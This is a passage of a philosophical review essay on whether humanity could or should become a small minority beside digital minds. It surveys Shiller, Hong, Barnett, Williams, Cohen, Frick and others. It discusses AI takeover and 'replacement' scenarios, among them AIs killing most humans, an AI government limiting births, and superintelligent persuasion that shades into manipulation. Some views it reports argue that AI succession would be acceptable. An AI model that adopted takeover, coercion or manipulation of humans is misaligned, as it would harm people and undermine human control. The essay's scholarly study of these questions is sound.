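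Shiller starts from a principle that most people accept, that we should not benefit ourselves when doing so harms future generations far more than it helps us. For example, it would be wrong to keep warming the climate for profit, even if the choice changed who was later born. He then argues for a matching principle, that we should make future generations much better off whenever this requires a fairly small sacrifice from us, even if it changes who they are.

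Someone might accept the first principle but reject the second because they think harming people is worse than failing to help them. Shiller replies that this distinction is hard to apply when every policy brings different people into existence, because no particular person is harmed or helped and we can only compare how much welfare each future contains. He adds that most large policies have good and bad effects on the far future, and that we could hardly justify any of them if the good effects didn't count.

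Shiller has in mind a process without force or suicide. People could stop having biological children, or each generation could be much smaller than the last. If each were half the size of the one before, the population would fall from 8.2 billion to zero in about 33 generations, or roughly 900 years. The last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. Shiller thinks this would be the good and decent thing for the species to do, but he does not claim that people have a strict duty to do it or that anyone should stop them from having children.

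One objection is that human lives gain depth from imperfection and struggle. Shiller accepts that overcoming obstacles makes a life better, but answers that artificial beings could have limits and obstacles too.

The argument is weaker on the condition about cost, because many people want human grandchildren and would see the end of humanity as a great loss, even if it were gentle. The gain to the future also shrinks as replacement proceeds. Once humans use only 0.01% of resources, replacing them adds about 0.01% to future welfare. Shiller's principle therefore supports giving most resources to artificial beings far more clearly than it supports removing the last humans. Still, 0.01% of an enormous future could be a great many good lives.

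### A theory with a best human share

Hong proposes a rare kind of welfarist theory, one on which the best number of humans is neither zero nor as many as possible. He calls it Group Prioritarianism. Ordinary prioritarians give priority to individuals who are badly off, and Hong gives it to groups. He first adds up the welfare of all humans, W_h, and of all supers, W_s, and then applies a flattening curve g to each total:

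V = g(W_h) + g(W_s).

When supers already have a vast amount of welfare, a little more adds almost nothing to the value of the world. The same resources may then do more good if they go to humans, even though humans use them less efficiently.

Suppose humans get a fraction x of all resources and supers get the rest, and supers are k times as efficient. If g is the square root, the value of the world is

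V = √x + √(k(1 − x)).

This is highest when moving a little more to either group would make no difference, which happens when (1 − x) ÷ x = k. The best human share of resources is therefore

x = 1 ÷ (1 + k).

Humans should get about 0.1% if k = 1,000 and about 0.01% if k = 10,000. Hong finds the second figure striking because it matches Shulman and Bostrom's, but they did not derive theirs from any value of k, so the match is a coincidence.

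The best human share is even smaller when measured by minds or welfare. If k = 1,000 and ten supers can live on the resources of one human, then at the best share humans would be about 0.01% of all minds and have about a millionth of all welfare. The world would improve as the human share fell to this point, and would get worse only if the share fell further.

If g is the natural logarithm instead, humans should get exactly half of all resources, however efficient the supers are. Hong gives only these two curves, but the same calculation yields a general formula that is not in his paper. Take the family of curves

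g(w) = w^(1−r) ÷ (1 − r),

where a higher r means that the curve flattens faster, and the logarithm takes the place of the formula at r = 1. At the best split, the last unit of resources adds the same value in either group, so

x^(−r) = k × [k(1 − x)]^(−r).

Rearranging gives the ratio of human to super resources:

x ÷ (1 − x) = k^(−(1−r)/r).

For k = 1,000, the results are as follows.

| r | Best human share of resources |
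|---|---|
| 0.25 | about one billionth |
| 0.5 (square root) | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 9% |
| 1 (logarithm) | 50% |
| 2 | 97% |

The answer ranges from almost nothing to almost everything, depending on r. Hong chose the square root for its simplicity and does not argue that it is the right curve. No obvious experiment or intuition would show whether r is 0.5 or 1.

The curve also determines how bad human extinction would be. With square roots and k = 1,000, giving the humans' 0.1% to the supers lowers the value of the world by about 0.05%. This is far short of what Greaves calls an existential catastrophe, the loss of most of the future's value. With logarithms, the loss is infinite, because the logarithm falls without limit as the humans' welfare approaches zero. The loss becomes finite if the welfare of past humans also counts towards their group's total, as Hong's treatment of reparations for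 old injustices suggests.

### Which groups count

The results of Hong's theory also depend on what counts as a group. The theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism if every individual is a separate group, and the total view or something like it if humans and supers are one group. Both views again imply that a world without humans would be better.

Hong suggests that a distinction between groups matters if it helps explain large differences in welfare, as the distinction between humans and supers would. But he does not think anyone can define the right groups without first consulting their judgements about who should get what. This makes the theory less useful as a defence of humanity. Someone who doubts that humans deserve a reserved share can also doubt that they are the kind of group that deserves one.

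Dividing the super-beneficiaries into several groups would also change the result. Shulman and Bostrom point out that some digital minds might differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat. If there were 99 distinct kinds, all equally efficient, each group would get an equal share even with logarithmic returns, and humans would get 1% instead of half.

Splitting groups creates another problem. Suppose a single group has a total welfare of 1,000, and a government begins to mistreat bald people slightly, so that they become a separate group. With square roots, one group with 1,000 has a value of about 32, while two groups with 500 each have a combined value of about 45, so slight oppression would seem to have improved the world. To avoid this, Hong treats worlds that contain different groups as incomparable. But then creating the oppressed group does not make the world worse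 either, and the theory cannot be used to decide whether to create supers, because it applies only once both humans and supers exist. Hong admits that he leans towards this rule "in the interests of humanity".

He also raises the case of The Few and The Masses. The Few are a handful of extremely happy royals. The Masses are a huge population whose lives are barely worth living, but there are so many of them that their total welfare is greater than that of The Few. A rare resource could either double the welfare of everyone in The Masses or create one more royal with a decent life. If g flattens fast enough, Hong's theory favours creating the royal, although a theory about helping the disadvantaged should favour helping The Masses.

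Neither of his own two curves has this result. With square roots, doubling The Masses' welfare adds more value the more of them there are. With logarithms, it adds about 0.69 however many there are, and the new royal could add that much only by doubling The Few's total welfare. The problem arises when r is above 1, which is also when humans get more than half of all resources. So the objection rules out the curves that give humans the largest share, but not the square root or the logarithm.

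Hong suggests either adding up welfare within each group differently or accepting the result. He notes that insects could regard themselves as The Masses and humans as The Few, so a rule that always favoured The Masses might give everything to insects. A rule that always favoured the happiest would give everything to supers.

Another way to protect humans is to give up impartiality. AI Frontiers recommends "Eigenism", on which each person weights the welfare of others by how closely connected they are to her. If a human gives a super's welfare less than 1/k of the weight she gives another human's, she will prefer to give resources to humans. But a super could use the same theory to favour other supers. Shulman and Bostrom observe that people may become closer to the AIs they work with than to human strangers on the other side of the world.

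### Barnett on astronomical waste

In 2024 Barnett doubted that a world with few humans would be morally very bad. He has since given a fuller reason, in reply to an argument in Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste*. Bostrom estimates that a civilisation spread through space could eventually support far more than 10^23 human lives, so he argues that even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction would be worth more than saving billions of people by speeding up technology.

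Barnett (2026) replies in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* that this reasoning suits an asteroid better than AI. A large enough asteroid might permanently end intelligent life from Earth, whereas AIs that destroyed humanity would presumably survive and could build a civilisation and settle space themselves. Barnett calls this outcome a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but in his view it would not be the loss of 10^23 future lives.

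The distinction affects how much delay in AI development is worthwhile. Barnett would accept a one-year delay to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay to cut it by one. In an online exchange in 2025, he assumed that about 68 million people would die each year during a pause, or 680 million over a decade, and that AI-driven medicine could have saved them. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about 82 million expected deaths. If AI would have saved only one in eight of the 680 million, the expected deaths from delay and from extinction would be about equal. Charlie Guthmann, in a comment on Barnett's post, notes that new drugs take years to test and approve, and that someone who considers the far future unpredictable cannot simply assume the near-term benefits.

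Another commenter, Denkenberger, disputes the central claim, arguing that replacement would be a merely local disaster only if an AI civilisation had almost exactly the same value as a human one. If the two differed even slightly, the difference over 10^23 lives would far outweigh the deaths of eight billion people. Barnett answers that preventing an AI takeover now might only delay the loss of human control, so the gain would be a somewhat longer period of human rule on Earth, not a human universe. Denkenberger replies that this answer works only if humans are certain to lose control eventually. If there were a one in a billion chance that humans would keep control permanently, and this would make the future better by a tenth of the value of 10^23 good lives, the expected gain would still equal 10^13 lives, over 1,000 times the present population.

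Denkenberger's reply shows that the stakes could be astronomical, but not whether humans should keep control. If AIs would create more welfare than humans, the same arithmetic supports handing over control. Barnett's better defence is that nobody can predict effects over billions of years, but that also weakens his own claim that an AI civilisation would make up for the loss of a human one. Toby Tremlett points out in the same discussion that a human could use AI to make a biological weapon that kills everyone before AIs can run power stations without people, which would leave no successors.

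In 2025 Barnett also argued that many people who want to delay AI for the sake of the far future are not being strictly utilitarian. He suspects they value the human species as a category, above both the welfare of future AIs and the lives of people alive today. To test this, he imagined two futures. In one, everyone alive gets another 100 years in utopia, then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens take over the world. In the other, everyone lives through two hellish years and dies painfully, and new humans replace them. He expects most people to prefer the first, even though humanity goes extinct in it.

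They probably would, but the test pairs extinction with a century of happiness, and survival with torment. At most, it shows that there are some sacrifices people would not make to preserve the species. A test of whether they value the species at all would have to keep the present generation's lives the same in both futures and change only who came next.

### Would successors be conscious?

Barnett's argument works for a welfarist only if our successors have lives that can go well. Bostrom described the alternative as "a Disneyland without children", a society full of marvels in which nobody experiences anything. Others call it a "zombie universe", after the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a conscious person but has no experiences.

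A zombie universe could come about without violence. Suppose uploads insist they are conscious, and most people believe them. Life as an upload looks safer and more pleasant, so everyone eventually chooses to become one. If the uploads feel nothing, humanity will have ended all the welfare it knew of while believing it was creating paradise. Alternatively, a few humans might remain in comfort while digital minds use nearly all resources.

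Barnett thinks this worry rests on a confusion. He sees no reason to suppose that biological matter can produce moral value and sophisticated computers can't. Many philosophers agree that how a mind works matters and what it is made of doesn't, but others disagree. The dispute does not depend on whether zombies are possible. David Chalmers thinks they are possible in principle, but that under the actual laws of nature a close enough digital copy of a human brain would be conscious. Ned Block thinks zombies are impossible, but that only biological minds can be conscious.

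Even if Chalmers is right, his view applies more clearly to copies of human brains than to AIs with a different design. Dylan Richardson, commenting on Barnett's post, thinks AI minds could be much stranger than Barnett expects. They might have only brief flashes of experience that end with each task, or feel agony that stops only when a human approves of their work.

On the total view, even strong doubts about whether supers are conscious might not favour humans. If supers are 1,000 times as efficient and have a 1% chance of being conscious, giving them resources still produces ten times as much expected welfare as giving the same resources to humans. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) describes a planet covered in computers that have a 1% chance of hosting a hundred trillion blissful AIs, with a modest number of humans as janitors. The expected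 number of happy AIs is a trillion, more than 100 times today's human population, but there is a 99% chance that the janitors are the only beings there with any welfare.

This calculation assumes that the AIs would be happy if they were conscious. If their lives were as likely to be terrible as wonderful, their expected welfare would be zero. It also assumes that a small chance of an enormous gain is worth taking. Someone who rejects this second assumption has a good reason to keep a human reserve as insurance, because it sacrifices little welfare if the AIs are conscious and preserves the only known source of welfare if they aren't. A negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering, would see things differently, since a universe without experience contains no suffering.

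### Would successors create value?

Conscious AIs might still use the universe badly. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, once called "which AIs are good successors?" his best guess for the most important question in moral philosophy. He uses "unaligned" to describe, roughly, an AI that isn't trying to do what its operators want. Such an AI could still create something of value, and he wanted to know when people should be glad to let it inherit the world.

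Christiano illustrated the question with a deliberately implausible plan. People run a simulation of Earth until intelligent life evolves in it. When its civilisation is slightly less mature than ours, they show it the real world and hand over control. The simulated beings would not share all our values, but they might have their own art, friendships and sense of fairness. Christiano finds the golden rule compelling here, since we would want others in our position to do the same for us. It would be difficult to choose the right civilisation. One version of the plan would admit only civilisations that would hand over power to others on similar terms, but people would have to predict this about beings they barely understood.

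Christiano thinks an AI's preferences matter far more than its experiences. The AIs in charge would decide how to use the resources of whole galaxies, and their own experiences might be a tiny part of the result. He also doubts that AIs with unrelated goals would produce much value by accident. Suppose a human civilisation spends just 1% of its resources on creating lives as good as possible, producing 1,000 units of welfare per unit spent, while an AI civilisation produces welfare only as a by-product, at 1 unit per unit of resources. From the same resources, the human civilisation creates about ten times as much welfare, even if the other 99% of its spending creates none.

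Barnett expects AIs to be less alien than this. Companies train them on human writing and want them to work well with people, so AIs may acquire complex and recognisably human preferences. He also points out that most humans do not try very hard to maximise the welfare of all sentient beings, so AIs should be compared with real humans rather than ideal utilitarians. This is fair, but it does not show that the two civilisations would be equally good. Humans have at least some concern for others, and whether AIs in power would have more or less is an open empirical question.

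An indifferent AI civilisation could even be worse than an empty universe. If pain were useful for directing worker machines, AIs that did not care about suffering might create it on a vast scale. If other intelligent life could evolve elsewhere, an expanding civilisation with no welfare of its own might take the space that life needed. On the total view, either outcome would be worse than a war that killed everyone on Earth and left no such civilisation behind. The value of replacement therefore depends on which AIs take over, and Barnett's distinction between an asteroid and AI does not settle that.

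### When other beings outweigh humans

The problem of super-beneficiaries has a counterpart among living animals. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong combine two claims that many people would find reasonable. The first is that we owe a being moral concern in proportion to its capacity for experiences such as pleasure and pain. The second is that many insects have at least a millionth of an average human's capacity. There are about 10^19 insects, so together they would matter as much as 10^13 humans, or about 1,200 times the present population.

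On those assumptions, humans already account for less than 0.1% of the moral concern owed to humans and insects together. Digital minds would reduce that share further. Most people don't live as if they believed this, so they must reject one of the two claims or think that something besides the amount of experience matters.

In a review of three books, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong discuss the philosopher Jeff Sebo, who accepts what he calls the "rebugnant conclusion" that, other things being equal, we should choose a population of ants over a population of humans if the ants would have more total welfare. He expects that the best future population will consist of either a huge number of very small beings or a few enormous ones. Shulman and Bostrom make a similar point about digital minds, arguing that it would be a suspicious coincidence if minds of exactly human size produced welfare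 most efficiently.

Sebo still gives practical reasons to keep humans for now. Insects may have bad lives on the whole, since most die young, and humans could one day improve those lives or spread happy beings through the galaxy. These reasons depend on humans being useful as caretakers, so they would no longer apply once machines could do the job better, which is also when humans would be most likely to need protection.

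A common reply is that humans have special importance because of their reason, emotional depth or social lives. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that if such abilities put human interests above those of ants, an AI with much greater abilities might have interests that outrank ours. They find it suspiciously convenient to suppose that only one threshold matters, that humans are just above it, and that nothing could ever pass a higher one.

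They agree that certain popular principles, together with recent science, imply that human interests should have drastically lower priority. One is tempted to accept this conclusion, while the other would rather reject or qualify the principles. Shiller and Hong differ in much the same way. Shiller argues from plausible premises that our species should end, while Hong starts from the conviction that sacrificing humanity would be wrong and looks for a theory that fits.

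Humans are poor judges of whether humans should be replaced, so the strength of our conviction that they should not be is limited evidence. But there is also little reason to trust the formulas in these cases. Philosophers developed them mainly by thinking about people, whose capacities for welfare differ by far less than a factor of 1,000. A rule that works well for dividing medicine between two patients may fail when weighing the claims of the human species against those of a population that could fill a galaxy.

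## Moral reasons beyond welfare

Shiller proposes that humanity should make way for happier beings. A person can reject this without adding up anyone's welfare. She may feel loyal to her own kind, want to keep what already exists, or think that nobody has the right to push her aside. But a reason to oppose extinction, or rule by AIs, may not be a reason to oppose a small human share of the population. In the secure 1% scenario, 10 billion people live safely beside 990 billion digital minds and keep a real say in decisions, so anyone who still objects must be objecting to the share itself.

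### Loyalty to the species

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended partiality towards humans in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He thought the universe has no point of view, so humans can be neither important nor unimportant to it. People who feel insignificant because the Earth is tiny are therefore as confused as people who think the cosmos was made for humans. By the same reasoning, becoming a tiny fraction of all minds would not make humans matter less. Humans matter to one another, and Williams thought this was enough to explain why "it's a human being" can be a reason for acting.

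Critics call this attitude "speciesism" and compare it to racism and sexism. They argue that "he's human" is no more a reason to favour someone than "he's white" is. Williams replied that favouring humans works differently. When racists and sexists had to justify themselves, they made false claims about the intelligence or character of the people they excluded, and these claims helped to keep racism and sexism going. People who send help when they hear that there are humans in a burning building don't rely on any such claim. Williams admitted that favouring humans could still be a prejudice despite this difference.

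Williams also asked what the critics would put in its place. The philosopher Peter Singer proposes traits such as self-awareness and rationality. If those traits matter because we value them, Williams answered, we value being human too. If they are simply better than other traits, someone has to explain what "better" means without bringing back the universe's point of view.

Utilitarians often appeal to an imaginary impartial observer who takes in everyone's suffering equally. Williams thought that anyone who really did this, even for a few seconds, would want to destroy the planet to end the suffering. Grau (2016) reports in *A Sensible Speciesism?* that Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu call this a straw man because it leaves out the happiness the observer would also take in.

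Savulescu also objects to the comparison with racism, arguing that racists could stop offering excuses and treat race as a basic reason, just as Williams treats humanity. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes work, and that an attitude can be deeply rooted in human life even if people might have lacked it. This is a fair defence of Williams's description, but a deeply rooted attitude can still be wrong, and Grau does not try to say how much being human should count. He even allows that a non-human could have a moral status equal to or higher than a human's.

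Williams's reply is also weaker for AIs than for animals. He pointed out that the only question about animals is how we should treat them, since they cannot ask for reasons or give any. A white man who thought that the only question about people of other races was how to treat them would already be prejudiced. Digital minds might be able to argue, object and make proposals, so humans who considered only how to treat them could be prejudiced in the same way.

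Williams discussed this difficulty using imagined aliens. In one case, the aliens are benevolent, reasonable and much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have found that cultural autonomy and too much pride in one's species cause trouble, so they will painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their customs. Some humans would collaborate and others would resist. Williams compared the resisters to a people defending its culture against a group that wants to absorb it. One difference is that humans and aliens could not intermarry, whereas farmers and hunter-gatherers did.

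If the aliens conclude that this part of the universe would be better without humans, a collaborator who accepts only principles that any rational being could share may even have to agree, since he can't be sure that his reluctance is more than another prejudice. Williams thought the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?"

That question will not persuade anyone who wants to know which side is right, and an AI could ask it of other AIs. But this loyalty shows why someone might refuse to be managed or removed, however good the managers are. The refusal has little to do with numbers, since resisters would have the same complaint against a dozen aliens running human affairs as against a trillion. In the secure 1%, humans still run their own lives, so the resisters would have nothing to resist. Williams mentions that two very different species might do best to sign a non-aggression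 pact and live apart.

### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) described a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something better could replace them. He distinguished several sources of this bias. People value some things as the particular things they are, and others because of a personal connection. They may also think that they should accept some things as given and not try to improve them.

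His main argument is that I can't cherish something if I would replace it as soon as a better one came along, although I could use a car on those terms. If I would happily destroy a fine statue to make a slightly finer one, I value only the statue's beauty and not the statue itself. A total utilitarian values people in a similar way, because on that view a happier person fully makes up for the loss of a happy one.

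Cohen's bias counts directly against Beneficent Replacement if the human to be replaced already exists. How far it protects her depends on its strength, and a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection that includes Cohen's paper, notes that the bias is not absolute. In Hong's example, the resources for one human could support ten supers, each with 100 times her welfare. If we treat the bias as a multiplier on the value of whatever already exists, it would have to be above 1,000 to protect her, far more than is needed to stop someone from swapping a statue for a slightly better one.

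Individual humans also die whether or not anyone replaces them. Cohen's principle gives no reason to have children for their own sake, because they do not exist yet. A follower of Cohen who opposes a gentle extinction has to say that humanity itself is a valuable existing thing, like an old college or a language. She can then object to letting humanity end, but not to humans being a small share of the population as such, because adding 990 billion digital minds need not destroy anything.

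Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, finds several problems with Cohen's principle. One concerns All Souls, the Oxford college that was among Cohen's favourite examples of something worth preserving. If All Souls admitted undergraduates, hosted children's birthday parties and turned itself into a Christian record label, Cohen would surely want it to reverse these changes the next day if it could. But the transformed college would by then exist and might have some value, so the principle would give a reason to keep it as it is and no reason to restore the old one.

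Likewise, the principle would favour keeping human institutions before digital minds took over, but keeping the digital ones afterwards. Anyone who then wanted to bring back human leadership would need some other argument.

Nebel prefers to limit the bias to valuable beings for whom things can go well or badly, and to base it on concern for their good. This version protects a person better than a statue. It would protect humanity as a whole only if a species can have a good of its own, apart from the good of its members.

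Some utilitarians may be able to accept much of what Cohen wanted. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that someone who aims for the best outcome can count historical significance as part of what makes an outcome good. An original painting may then be worth more than a better copy. Humans would have a unique history in a digital civilisation, as the species that began it. That is a reason to keep humans around, although a small population would satisfy it.

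### The final value of humanity

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not just for what it does for anyone. He contrasts this with the view that humanity should survive because more happy people would then live.

Frick argues against the idea that only the number of happy lives matters. If that were true, many trillions of people all living at once and then dying out would be as good as the same number spread over millions of years. Most people would prefer the long history. Frick can explain why, because we can cherish, protect or savour a thing without wanting more instances of it. Someone who loves the Great Sphinx of Giza, for example, wants it to last but has no reason to build a second one.

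Finneron-Burns uses the Sphinx to explain Frick's idea, but argues that humanity is more like a forest. The Sphinx can last for thousands of years without replacement parts, while a forest survives only if new trees replace those that die. Valuing humanity therefore does commit people to creating more humans, though not to making the population as large as possible. She also asks how many humans it takes to make up humanity, just as one might ask how many trees make a forest, and finds no clear answer.

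Ten billion people would be enough by any reasonable standard, and so would a few hundred million with working cities, schools and universities. A forest also stays the same forest if someone plants a much larger one beside it, and the same would be true of humanity if only its share of the world shrank. So Frick's view gives no reason to object to humans being a secure 1% of the world.

But Frick wants humanity to last "in a flourishing state", not merely to survive. The capacities he values include complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, science and a sense of history, so a population that let AIs do all its thinking, as in the variant of The Stupid Virus, would not satisfy him, however large it was. He also imagines humans who live in separate generations, each starting from nothing and unaware of the one before, so that the species survives but much of what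 we mean by "humanity" is gone.

Digital minds might have every capacity on Frick's list, but it would not follow that they could take humanity's place. A woman may love her husband for his wit and kindness without being willing to exchange him for a wittier and kinder man. But this defence, much like Cohen's, relies on attachment to a particular thing, and beings without that attachment may not find it convincing.

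### Later people and digital heirs

Billions of people will die, many of them painfully, even if humanity never goes extinct. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen observes that the key difference from extinction seems to be that others will survive them, and he asks why that matters so much.

In his 2013 book Death and the Afterlife, the New York University philosopher Samuel Scheffler uses "afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age but the Earth will be destroyed 30 days after they die. In a second case, taken from P. D. James's novel The Children of Men, everyone has become infertile. Nobody dies early, but the people now alive will be the last.

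Scheffler thought many people in such a world would lose interest in much of what they do now. There would be little point in starting cancer research that needed 50 years to produce a treatment. He suspected that people would also lose interest in activities that do not obviously depend on the future, such as writing and scholarship, because they see them as part of a continuing history. He concluded that, in some ways, the existence of strangers who are not yet born matters more to us than our own survival.

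This is partly a claim about psychology, and it may be wrong about some people. Someone could go on enjoying music and dinner with friends in a world without children. But if Scheffler is right, extinction would harm people before it happened, even if everyone had freely chosen not to have children.

Digital minds could carry on some human projects in place of later humans. A mathematician might be glad that they will build on her theorem. They could also read her letters, keep up her university and finish a history she left half written. But they would not need a cure for cancer, and they could not carry on a family, or a cuisine that depends on human taste. Most importantly, they would have to care about what they inherited, because a songwriter who wanted people to sing her songs would gain little from having them merely stored in an archive.

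Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, consider building such heirs deliberately, in case a slow disaster such as climate change or repeated epidemics threatens to end the species. The heirs would be humanoid robots that learn important human characteristics by imitation. Lavazza and Vilaça think the heirs should be at least sentient or rational, but suggest that even heirs without experiences could preserve human knowledge and skills, perhaps for alien visitors.

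That "or" makes a large difference for Scheffler's purposes, because a rational machine that felt nothing might continue a research programme, but it is hard to see how it could cherish anything. Lavazza and Vilaça also have machines in mind as a last resort. Parents who would leave their house to a robot if all their children had died would not necessarily choose the robot over living children.

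Scheffler's later work gives another reason why digital heirs may not seem good enough today. As Nebel explains it, Scheffler thinks that valuing something involves being attached to it, and that people can become attached only to things they are acquainted with. People now know human traditions but have never met the digital minds that might follow. If that changes, someone who has worked beside digital colleagues for 40 years might be as content to leave a laboratory to them as to younger humans.

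None of this requires later humans to be in the majority. The Dharawal community at La Perouse still passes on its language and culture, although Indigenous people are a small minority in Australia. The people who teach the language need successors who will speak it, but they do not need most Australians to speak it.

### How a change happens

Torres's distinction between going extinct and being extinct can also apply to a decline that stops short of extinction. The decline may involve killing, theft or coercion, and the resulting world may be better or worse regardless of how it came about.

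Suppose the human population falls from 8.2 billion to about 64 million in one of four ways:

- For seven generations, or roughly 190 years, couples freely choose to have one child on average.
- Most people freely choose to upload their minds, and those who remain in their bodies have just enough children to keep their numbers steady.
- An AI government limits every couple to one child for seven generations.
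- AIs kill more than 99% of humanity in a single year.

All four cases end with the same number of humans, so the human share is also the same if the number of digital minds is. The killing wrongs more than 8 billion people. Nobody dies early under the one-child rule, but billions of couples lose control over one of the most important decisions of their lives. If people knowingly choose small families for themselves, it is hard to say who has a complaint. Torres, who judges extinction only by the process, would find nothing bad in that choice. Someone who regrets the lost future would still have less to regret than after extinction, because the remaining 64 million people could later decide to have larger families.

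Uploading is harder to judge. Someone who uploads her mind has changed her body and may live for thousands of years if the upload is still her, but if it is only a copy, she has died, probably without meaning to. Her consent would count for little if the company that sold her the procedure hid its doubts about whether she would survive it.

Economic pressure can also make a choice less free, even if no one gives an order. Suppose AIs have bid up the price of land and energy until a couple who wanted three children can afford only one. The couple still decide for themselves, as couples in expensive cities do now. Whether this is unjust depends on how the AIs got their wealth, who wrote the property laws, and whether humans had a fair chance to change them. Persuasion raises a similar problem. People might freely accept a good argument for having fewer children, but if the AI making the argument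 was far more intelligent than they were, they might not be able to tell whether it was manipulating them.

Individual consent is not always enough when a choice affects a whole community. If 95% of a town's people upload, each may have the right to leave, but the remaining 5% did not agree to lose their neighbours, their hospital and most of their children's potential playmates. The people who left may not have wronged them, but others might still owe them help, especially if public policy encouraged uploading.

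### Dispossession and self-government

Two further wrongs, dispossession and the denial of self-government, can occur whatever share of the population the victims make up. British settlers in Australia were dispossessing Aboriginal people of their land for decades before the settlers became the majority. If AIs took humans' property when humans still made up 90% of all minds, the wrong would be the same as at 1%, and it would have more victims.

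Being a majority does not guarantee self-government either. Black South Africans made up most of the country's population under apartheid but could not vote in national elections. If the powerless 1% became 60% of the population but remained powerless, they would still lack self-government.

Most adults would not want a guardian to take over their money, their marriage and their choice of work, even if the guardian made fewer mistakes, because they care about making these decisions themselves. For the same reason, a people can object to a kind government it did not choose, as the resisters in Williams's story do. Some people would still accept rule by AIs that governed better than humans do.

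This right to self-government has limits, because digital minds may have it too. If the 990 billion are like Emma, the AI who has no say in the laws she lives under, humans cannot protect their own self-government by ruling over them. Humans can still claim a fair say in shared decisions and control over matters that mainly concern themselves. Both claims are compatible with humans being a small share of the population.

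### What an acceptable successor would be like

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, combines several of these reasons in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). In his optimistic future, AIs and humans live together peacefully for a while, and some merge. The AIs and cyborgs then settle the galaxy, while ordinary humans stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they prefer robot partners to human ones. The new civilisation has art, philosophy, political squabbles and fond memories of its ancestors. In his pessimistic future, an unconscious AI kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips.

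Alexander expects something in between, and whether he would accept it depends on what the successors are like. He wants them to be conscious, since the end of all consciousness might be a total loss. He would also find it easier to accept them if they were clearly separate individuals rather than one hive mind. He hopes they would have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. An AI with almost any goal would have some use for physics, but music may be a by-product of how human brains happen to work, and a ruthlessly efficient AI might never develop it.

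He doubts that people could avoid the problem by merging with AIs. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat the programs alone, but the human partner now adds nothing. He expects any similar period for cyborgs to end before anyone can build them.

Even if the successors met all these conditions, Alexander would not let them take over by force. He imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and presumably just as conscious, with hopes and dreams. Alexander would still want humans to defeat them if they could. He does not think this is prejudice, just as it was not racist for Native Americans to want to survive English colonisation. He appeals to basic rights to life, liberty and property.

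The conditions about consciousness and art help decide whether a future without humans would be worth having. The condition about force concerns whether anyone may impose that future on people who are still alive. A successor could meet one kind of condition without the other. For example, gentle machines that felt nothing might inherit the Earth without wronging anyone, and brilliant, joyful beings might take it by mass murder. None of these conditions sets how many humans there should be, and Alexander's optimistic future could contain none.

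In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel responds to the claim that humans should give way to a more valuable species by asking who that species would be more valuable to. In her view, value is "always value to someone", and humans are valuable to themselves.

This is close to Williams's view, and it blocks one quick argument for replacement. If nothing is valuable from the point of view of the cosmos, humans can't have a duty to the cosmos to step aside. But digital minds could be "someone" too, and their lives could be valuable to them. Samuel's principle explains why humans need not volunteer for extinction, but it gives digital minds no reason to make room for humans. The two groups would still need a fair way to live together.

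Samuel also rejects the idea that humans should stay as they are, because the species has always changed. For example, the diet that came with farming changed the shape of human jaws. She wants a new humanism for deciding which changes to embrace and which to refuse. The group she calls "us" could therefore change over time, and some people might come to include enhanced humans, uploads or AIs they had known for years.

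### Reasons that depend on the share itself

A few reasons do seem to depend on the proportion of humans, though most of them are fairly weak.

If a trillion minds had equal votes, each human's vote would have about 1/120 of the weight it would have among 8.2 billion people. But world population has grown about eightfold since 1800, and few people think that later generations wronged earlier ones by diluting their votes. Humans would have a stronger complaint as a group, because digital minds could outvote them whenever the two groups disagreed. Letting humans govern their own affairs would remove much of this complaint, but they could still be outvoted on questions that affect everyone.

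Humans would also produce a smaller share of the common culture. If humans were 1% of all minds and every mind wrote equally much, humans would write one new book in a hundred, even if they wrote more books than ever. Icelandic, for example, has a rich literature and more speakers than it used to, though still fewer than half a million. It is under pressure because the English-speaking world is so much larger, and young Icelanders are surrounded by films, games and software in English. A human culture of 10 billion people might come under the same pressure from a digital culture 99 times its size.

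Some goods are also scarce by nature. Only one mind can be the first to prove a theorem, and only a few stories can be known to everybody. People who hoped humans would keep making the great discoveries would lose something real as the human share fell. This loss deserves some weight, but it would be hard to justify preventing billions of good lives to avoid it.

If standing means being the leading species, a fall in the human share may well threaten it. But aristocrats also lost that kind of standing as other people grew richer, and few people think the others should have stayed poor to prevent that. Standing can also mean being someone to whom others owe reasons, and a human has just as much of that in a large population as in a small one.

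The fraction of minds that are human may also affect how far others should accept humans' loyalty to one another. Williams noticed, without trying to explain it, that many people dislike group loyalty in dominant groups but approve of it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. This may be because a dominant group's loyalty tends to shut others out, while a weaker group may need loyalty to survive. Humans who now reserved every right and resource for themselves would look like the dominant group. If they were 1% of minds and had little power, keeping some land, schools and laws of their own would be much easier to defend.

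## Forecasts, opinion surveys and statements by AI developers

How likely humans are to become a small minority, and how many people would welcome that, are empirical questions. Researchers have asked experts to forecast the growth of digital minds and surveyed the public about extinction and superhuman AI. Several AI developers have also said what sort of future they want. Hardly any of these forecasts, surveys and statements are about the human share of the world itself, so most provide only indirect evidence.

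### How soon digital minds could outweigh humans

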